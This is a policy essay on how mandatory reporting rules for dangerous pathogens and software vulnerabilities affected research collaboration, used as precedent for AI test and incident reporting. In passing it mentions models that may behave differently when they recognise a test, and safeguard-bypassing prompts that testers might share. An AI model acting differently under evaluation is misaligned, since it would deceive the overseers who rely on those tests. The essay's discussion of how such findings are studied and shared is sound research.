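In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, used a faked letterhead to buy three vials of plague bacteria by post. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) recounts that Congress responded with a law requiring laboratories to register before sending or receiving certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people. Investigators asked for a list of laboratories that held the bacterium, but the list was probably incomplete because laboratories that had never transferred a sample did not have to register.

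Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended registration to every laboratory that possessed a select agent. They added inspections and background checks, and barred nationals of countries that the United States regards as sponsors of terrorism from access to the agents, unless they were permanent residents. In 2012 the government tightened security for the most dangerous agents, including anthrax and Ebola.

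Reporting is a fairly small part of this system. Laboratories must tell the government about any theft, loss or release. For a theft or loss, the regulation requires them to report the agent, the amount, the time and the place, and to submit a form within seven days, according to CustomsMobile's copy. These reports resemble AI incident reports much more than reports of test results. In 2024 laboratories reported nine losses, eight of which were record-keeping errors, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic*.

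### Anthrax and Ebola research

M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published the main study of these rules in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2010. They compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules do not cover, as the comparison group. The number of anthrax and Ebola papers rose after 2002, but funding rose faster, so each paper cost more. Morse gives their figures for papers per million dollars.

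| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

*Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, so the rules cannot explain the whole increase for anthrax and Ebola papers. Relative to the cost of a *Klebsiella* paper, the cost of an anthrax paper rose to about 3.7 times its earlier level, and the cost of an Ebola paper to about 1.5 times.

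Even that probably overstates the rules' effect. The government put a lot of new money into the field after the anthrax letters, and scientists take years to turn new grants into papers. Morse points out that the study did not account for the kind of research involved or the rising cost of animal experiments, and that universities were making scientists pay more of their salaries from grants. Morse helped lead the committee that designed the first American rules and so has a reason to defend them, but these are good objections.

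Strict safety rules can also leave research output unchanged. The University of California tightened its laboratory rules after a research assistant died in 2008. *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* found no significant change in the publication rate of laboratories that handled chemicals or biological material, compared with those that did theoretical or computational work.

The evidence on foreign partners is mixed. American scientists wrote more Ebola papers with foreigners after 2002. Joint anthrax papers declined in the part of the field that did not require live, virulent bacteria, which is odd because this work should have faced the fewest restrictions. Over-compliance or a change in what funders wanted could explain the decline. Grant reported in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, said the laws had inhibited international collaborations.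 Her statement fits some anthrax research but not Ebola research.

CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show...* (2010) also reports that scientists did not leave the field in large numbers and that the US Army became much more willing to collaborate. However, new researchers came and went more quickly than in *Klebsiella* research.

Scientists told the Carnegie Mellon team that their partnerships had survived but that shipping samples, especially to or from other countries, had become much slower. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army laboratory, told Grant that her group had waited nine months for a virus sample from Germany, where an American soldier infected in Afghanistan had died. Hensley partly blamed other countries' own laws, which made partners hesitant to share samples, so American reporting rules alone could not explain that hesitation.

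In a 2004–2005 survey, over 20% of select-agent researchers said that the rules on these agents affected their ability to collaborate at home and abroad. In a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate select agents, but many feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers. Some scientists had a similar fear about making mistakes when declaring foreign ties.

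### Background checks, security and paperwork

Most studies of the pathogen rules cannot show which requirement caused a change. Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, tried to separate the effects of the requirements by talking to researchers, laboratory managers, companies and public health officials. They spoke to too few people to establish how common each problem was, but the answers are fairly specific.

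The cost of alarms, barriers and their maintenance was a major reason laboratories left the programme after the rules changed in 2005 and 2012. Personnel checks harmed collaboration more directly. Several institutions ended or greatly reduced their visiting-scientist programmes because they had to spend time and money clearing each visitor, even one whose home institution had already cleared them. Clearance took one to a few months for Americans and could take much longer for foreigners. Some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners because they could not afford to pay people waiting for permission to work.

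The government refused access to only 18 people in 2024, when 8,902 security assessments were active. Delays therefore probably affected more projects than refusals did, though some people may not have applied because they expected to be refused.

A 2017 provision required laboratories to show that their methods for killing pathogens worked. It did not explicitly tell them to repeat old experiments, but many had to do so to produce their own records for inspectors. Similarly, if regulators wanted an AI developer's own records of a test that a foreign institute had run, the developer might have to repeat the test, which would make the institute less useful as a partner.

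Berger and colleagues also found that institutions spend time documenting exemptions and reviewing proposals that a rule turns out not to cover. A law can therefore take up a university's time even if it never applies to the university's research. This is a more ordinary problem than over-compliance, because a university that understands the law may still have to check each project.

### How far AI resembles drugs and pathogens

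AI developers have at least as much reason as drug companies to protect their secrets. A drug company that publishes a trial usually still has a patent, and American regulators typically give an approved drug at least five years of exclusive rights. A developer that reveals a better way to draw out a model's abilities has much less protection, and its rivals might use it within weeks.

AI developers have less to gain than drug companies from waiting for one another's results. A drug company can save years of work by letting a competitor fail first, but an AI developer still has to test its own model and would lose customers by delaying a release. Waiting makes more sense for research on general questions, such as whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. If a developer expects a rival to publish an answer soon, it may put off a joint study with a university abroad.

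Hsu and colleagues found that companies short of money were especially likely to suspend projects after the 2007 law. The AI developers with the heaviest reporting duties are few and mostly rich, so they should be less likely to give up projects for lack of money. But because they are so few, one company's withdrawal could end a large share of the field's joint testing.

Drug trials are also much harder to change quietly than AI safety tests. The sponsor must state in advance what it will measure and when, and an abandoned trial stays in the registry. AI developers have no such fixed protocols, so outsiders would probably not notice if a developer dropped a joint test.

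Dangerous pathogens and the most capable AI models both create a risk of mass casualties, which gives governments a reason to check who has access. Unlike pathogen research, which can require shipping samples, model testing can be done remotely, so an institute in London can test a model in California over a secure connection. But a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. If lawmakers responded to that risk by requiring clearance for everyone who tests an unreleased model, the pathogen rules would be a useful warning, because a foreign tester who had to wait six months for clearance could easily miss the whole period before release.

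## Compulsory reporting of software flaws

Since 2021 China has required companies to tell the government about flaws in their software within 48 hours. In September 2026 the European Union began requiring reports of flaws that attackers are using. Chinese researchers kept reporting flaws to foreign companies after China's rule took effect, and the number of reports shows no clear drop attributable to the rule. The clearest losses of collaboration came from bans and licences that limited what researchers could share with foreigners, and some of these involved no report to a government.

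### Why the comparison is close

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker can exploit, for example to read other people's files. The person who finds it often lives in a different country from the company that has to fix it. Many companies pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities through "bug bounty" programmes. On one platform that handles these payments, researchers in the United States and the EU each received 15% of the money American companies paid in 2021, and researchers in China received 10%, according to *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Chinese researchers supplied 27% of all the flaws reported to Apple, Microsoft and Google's Android programme between 2017 and 2023, according to *From World Champions to State Assets* (Benincasa, 2024).

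Until a company fixes a reported software flaw, anyone who reads the report may be able to use it to break in. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, researchers from the Vietnamese company Viettel showed that they could get sensitive information out of Microsoft's SharePoint software. Three hacking groups ended up with the same two flaws (The Record, *Three hacking groups, two vulnerabilities and all eyes on China*).

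Some AI test results carry the same risk, particularly if they include the testers' prompts. The flaw rules are therefore a better guide to confidential filings and incident reports than to the public summaries California requires.

### China's 48-hour rule

China's regulation on vulnerabilities in network products took effect in September 2021. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) explains that companies doing business in China must report flaws in their own products, or in products they use, to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a fix exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. They also may not publish code that shows how to exploit a flaw.

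The regulation also limits whom researchers can tell privately. *Dragon Tails*, Scott and Herr's conference talk based on the Atlantic Council study, describes it as banning disclosure to everyone except the government and the affected company. A researcher in Shanghai can therefore report a Windows flaw to Microsoft but cannot discuss it with a colleague in Munich who studies the same software.

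The ministry has to pass the reports to the police ministry and to China's national centre for responding to cyberattacks. Cary and Del Rosso traced them further, through a database the centre runs, to a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, and to a known military contractor. *China’s Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, states that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. Microsoft thought the regulation was the "likely" reason Chinese hacking groups were using more previously unknown flaws in 2022, although Cary and Del Rosso point out that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

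Defenders abroad also got less information. The centre published fewer flaws in its database after the regulation took effect, and in 2022 it stopped publishing flaws in industrial control systems, probably because it was waiting for fixes.

### Chinese reports to foreign companies

Scott and colleagues looked for a drop in the number of flaws that Microsoft, Apple, VMware, F5 and Red Hat credited to Chinese organisations. They checked three dates: July 2020, when the reporting duty first appeared in a draft law; July 2021, when the government published the regulation; and September 2021, when it took effect. They found no significant change at Apple or VMware on any of these dates. F5 had never credited a Chinese company, so its number could not fall.

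Microsoft credited Chinese organisations with reporting 59 flaws in June 2020 and 11 in July. Scott and colleagues estimated what the Chinese total would have been in each later month if the earlier pattern had continued, using the totals before July and the number of reports from everyone else. They predicted an average of about 27 a month, but the actual average was about 11, which is 61% lower. The 95% interval for this reduction was 37% to 86%, so chance alone is a poor explanation.

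The reporting duty is also a poor explanation for the fall. Most of the fall came from one company, the security firm Qihoo 360, which had 691 credited flaws before July 2020 and 11 afterwards. On 5 June 2020, the US Commerce Department had put Qihoo on a trade restriction list. Other Chinese companies' reports fell at different times, which one would not expect if they were all reacting to the draft law. Tencent kept reporting for a few more months, while Baidu and Alibaba had mostly stopped in early 2019. Scott and colleagues concluded that the trade listing was the main cause.

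Benincasa has a different explanation. One researcher, Yuki Chen, accounted for nearly 70% of the reports from Qihoo's most productive team on Microsoft products. Chen left in 2020 with several colleagues to found a company called Cyber Kunlun. Between 2021 and 2023, Cyber Kunlun supplied over 40% of Chinese reports to Microsoft. Chen wrote over 60% of those, and therefore at least 24% of all Chinese reports to Microsoft in that period.

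The two explanations are compatible, since the trade listing may have been one reason to leave, but they affect the count differently. Scott and colleagues classified companies by country and did not try to locate individuals. If Microsoft credited someone by name alone, or credited a new company whose country the team did not know, the report would have dropped out of the Chinese total. Reports with no known country rose by a similar amount after July 2020. Scott and colleagues suspect that Microsoft was still working through reports from Qihoo and had stopped naming it. Either way, Chinese researchers may have lost public credit for more reports than they stopped sending.

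Benincasa's *From Vegas to Chengdu* (2024), written for the Swiss university ETH Zurich, uses individuals' affiliations where they can be traced and finds no fall in numbers.

| Company | Chinese reports per month, 2017–2020 | Chinese reports per month, 2021–2023 | Chinese share, 2017–2020 | Chinese share, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Android) | 19 | 19 | Over 50% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 18 | 22 | Over 25% | 18% |
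| Apple | 6 | 11 (to January 2022) | About 15% | 28% (to January 2022) |

China's share fell at Google and Microsoft because researchers elsewhere reported more. The later period begins eight months before the regulation took effect, and the Apple figures stop less than five months afterward, so they are very weak evidence of its effect. The Microsoft and Android figures are better evidence. They don't rule out deterrence, because reports might have grown faster without the regulation, but they are hard to reconcile with a large withdrawal of Chinese researchers.

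More fundamentally, these counts could miss a decline in research collaboration. The regulation still lets researchers report flaws to only one foreign recipient, the affected company, so they could keep sending reports to Microsoft even if all their joint work with foreign universities had ended. The counts also cover only Chinese reports to foreign companies, so they would not show whether a German company had stopped discussing flaws with its Chinese partner because the partner would have to tell the ministry within two days.

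### Punishment after Log4j

Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company, found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that millions of computers use. On 24 November 2021 he reported it by private email to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j. Scott and colleagues thought this was at least close to best practice. A month later the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

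It is unclear whether officials relied on the new regulation or on a clause in Alibaba's contract. Other companies could draw the same lesson either way, and an American government review board warned of a chilling effect on this kind of reporting. But Alibaba could have avoided the penalty by telling the ministry as well as Apache. A company that learned from the case might file more reports at home and still send them abroad, which fits the counts from Microsoft and Android.

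### The ban on foreign contests

China had barred its researchers from foreign hacking contests by 2018, three years before it required them to report software flaws. In 2017, teams from the Chinese companies Qihoo and Tencent had won nearly 80% of the prize money at Pwn2Own, where contestants demonstrate new flaws and the makers of the products then fix them. Chinese researchers stopped competing there after the ban. A domestic contest, the Tianfu Cup, opened in Chengdu in November 2018.

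Nobody tried to break into an iPhone or a Google Pixel at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2022 or 2023, which ended a 15-year run of attacks on Apple products there. *From Vegas to Chengdu* attributes this to the absence of the Chinese teams that had specialised in these phones, and describes it as very likely that China's security agencies now assess such flaws for their own use. This change is much sharper than any in the bug bounty figures after 2021.

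### Europe's duty and the experts' letter

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products such as routers, phones and software. Article 11 of the draft that lawmakers were negotiating in 2023 required companies to tell government agencies within 24 hours about any flaw that someone had exploited, even if no fix existed. In June, civil-society groups objected in EDRi's *Make vulnerability disclosure in the Cyber Resilience Act more secure, not less* (2023). On 3 October, 56 experts sent a second letter, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that joined them. Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Could be Exploited for Surveillance, Experts Warn* lists Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and internet pioneer Vint Cerf among the signatories.

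In R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), experts feared that "dozens of government agencies would have access to a real-time database" of unfixed flaws, which governments could use for spying and criminals could steal. They also argued that companies would become less welcoming to outsiders who reported flaws, because each report might start a legal deadline, and that researchers would then report less, knowing that a message to one company could reach many governments.

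The experts gave no figure for how many researchers a similar rule had deterred, though China's rule was an obvious one to check. Their worry about theft had better evidence, since attackers had already stolen details of flaws from well-protected government agencies. ISPAB, an American advisory board, was also concerned that early disclosure to European authorities would increase the risk of attacks.

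The experts asked for a ban on using the reports for intelligence or attacks, for reporting to begin only after a fix was public, and for an exemption for flaws that researchers exploit in good faith. The final law, which sets out the reporting duty in Article 14, largely meets the last request. Its definition, quoted in *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), requires reliable evidence that "a malicious actor" has abused the flaw without the system owner's permission. If a researcher in São Paulo finds a flaw in a German router and tells the manufacturer, the manufacturer doesn't have to report it to any government unless attackers are also using it. Most of the chain of events the experts predicted therefore no longer applies.

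Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline, and governments still receive reports before a fix exists. However, the first notice is only an early warning. The manufacturer sends an initial assessment within 72 hours and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or workaround is available, so it can withhold some details while the flaw is most dangerous.

Each report goes to the computer-security team of one EU country, which passes it to the teams in other countries where the product is on sale. In exceptional cases the first team can delay sharing, under conditions the Commission set in December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, normally gets a copy at once but may at first see only part of the information. The letter probably contributed to these safeguards, though the Commission, Parliament and national governments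 were still negotiating the text for their own reasons.

Reporting began on 11 September 2026. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, describes an English-only web form with no way to submit reports automatically. A manufacturer that chooses the wrong country's team may have to file again. Researchers cannot yet use the platform to report flaws voluntarily. Organisations that look after open-source software do not have to report until December 2027.

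These problems are normal for a new system, and they affect manufacturers. By early December there was no public evidence that researchers were reporting fewer flaws, but twelve weeks is too short to tell. The effect will be hard to measure even later, because the duty applies to any company that sells a covered product in the EU, wherever it is based. Nearly all the large companies that receive reports from researchers are affected at once, leaving few similar companies to compare them with.

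### Export controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and on technology with military uses. In December 2013 they added controls on the tools used to create and run "intrusion software" and on the technical knowledge needed to develop it, aiming to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. Intrusion software means programs that get past a computer's defences to extract data or take control.

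Security researchers share much the same knowledge when they explain to a foreign company how an attack on its product works. Under the controls, nobody had to report a flaw to a government, but a researcher might need an export licence before describing one to anyone abroad. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the controls in 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its staff discuss flaws across borders every day.

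The same year, Hewlett-Packard, which ran Pwn2Own, pulled out of the mobile-phone edition planned for Tokyo in November, blaming the difficulty of getting licences in real time. At such a contest, a Chinese team might demonstrate a flaw in Japan to an American organiser, who passes it to a phone maker in South Korea the same day, which is impossible if a licence takes weeks.

The contest returned to Tokyo in 2016 under a new owner, the Japanese company Trend Micro, although the international text had not yet changed. So Hewlett-Packard's lawyers may have been more cautious than the controls required, or a Japanese company may have found Japan's rules easier to handle. The US Commerce Department dropped its 2015 proposal after widespread objections, and American negotiators went back to the other members. In December 2017 the group exempted technical information that people exchange to get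 a flaw fixed or respond to a cyberattack.

### Reports and restrictions compared

| | China's regulation (2021) | EU Cyber Resilience Act (2026) | Wassenaar controls (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Industry ministry, which shares reports with the police and the national response centre | National security team and ENISA, then teams in other EU countries | None; exporters apply to their own government for a licence |
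| Deadline | 48 hours after discovery | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for an assessment, 14 days after a fix for the final report | Licence needed before sharing |
| Secrecy | Government learns of the flaw before the public; intelligence agencies get access | Confidential; officials can delay sharing in exceptional cases | No report to keep secret |
| Limits on sharing | No foreign recipients except the affected company; no publication before a fix without coordination | The reporting duty does not stop researchers from sharing with foreigners | Licence for some tools and knowledge; since 2017, exemption for fixing flaws and responding to attacks |

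The ban on foreign contests and the Wassenaar controls disrupted collaboration, though neither required anyone to report flaws. The American trade listing may have done the same, if it caused Qihoo's near-disappearance from Microsoft's records. China's regulation both requires reporting and limits sharing, and the one foreign channel it left open remained in heavy use. This pattern suggests that the limits caused most of the disruption.

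China's reporting duty is an imperfect test of whether such rules deter collaboration. Companies pay well for flaws (Microsoft once gave Qihoo's researchers $200,000 for a single one), so Chinese researchers had a strong reason to keep reporting to them despite the new duty. An unpaid project with a foreign university might not have continued under the same pressure. The European rule comes closest to a reporting duty on its own, which makes it the most useful case to follow, but it exempts most of what researchers find.

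Who receives a report may matter as much as the report itself. Foreigners have good reason not to share flaws with a Chinese partner when an intelligence agency is likely to read them. Under the AI reporting laws, reports go to civilian bodies such as California's emergency office. If one of these bodies began passing dangerous test results to its country's hackers or spies, foreign institutes would have the same reason to avoid collaborating, regardless of the law's confidentiality rules. The letter's proposed ban on offensive use would therefore suit AI reports, though outsiders could hardly check whether a government obeyed it.

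Current AI reporting laws do not generally forbid developers from sharing their results with foreign partners, so they resemble the European rule more than the Chinese one. A government could still add that restriction after reading a report, as the National Security Agency reportedly tried to do with cryptography research in 2026. The Wassenaar exemption is a precedent for protecting developers' right to share their results.

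An exemption for AI would have to cover more recipients than one for software. Usually only one company can fix a flaw in Windows. If testers in London find prompts that get round one model's safeguards, the same prompts may work on models from five other developers, and an institute in Singapore may be the first to find out which models are affected. Under an exemption that covered only the affected developer, the London testers could not share the prompts with the Singapore institute, which would have to discover them for itself.

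Deadlines need a different approach too. Most software flaws stop being dangerous once users install a fix, so withholding the details until then makes sense. A developer can also repair the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers. But if people have downloaded the model's weights, nobody can fix every copy. A rule that allowed sharing only after a fix could then keep the results from foreign researchers indefinitely.
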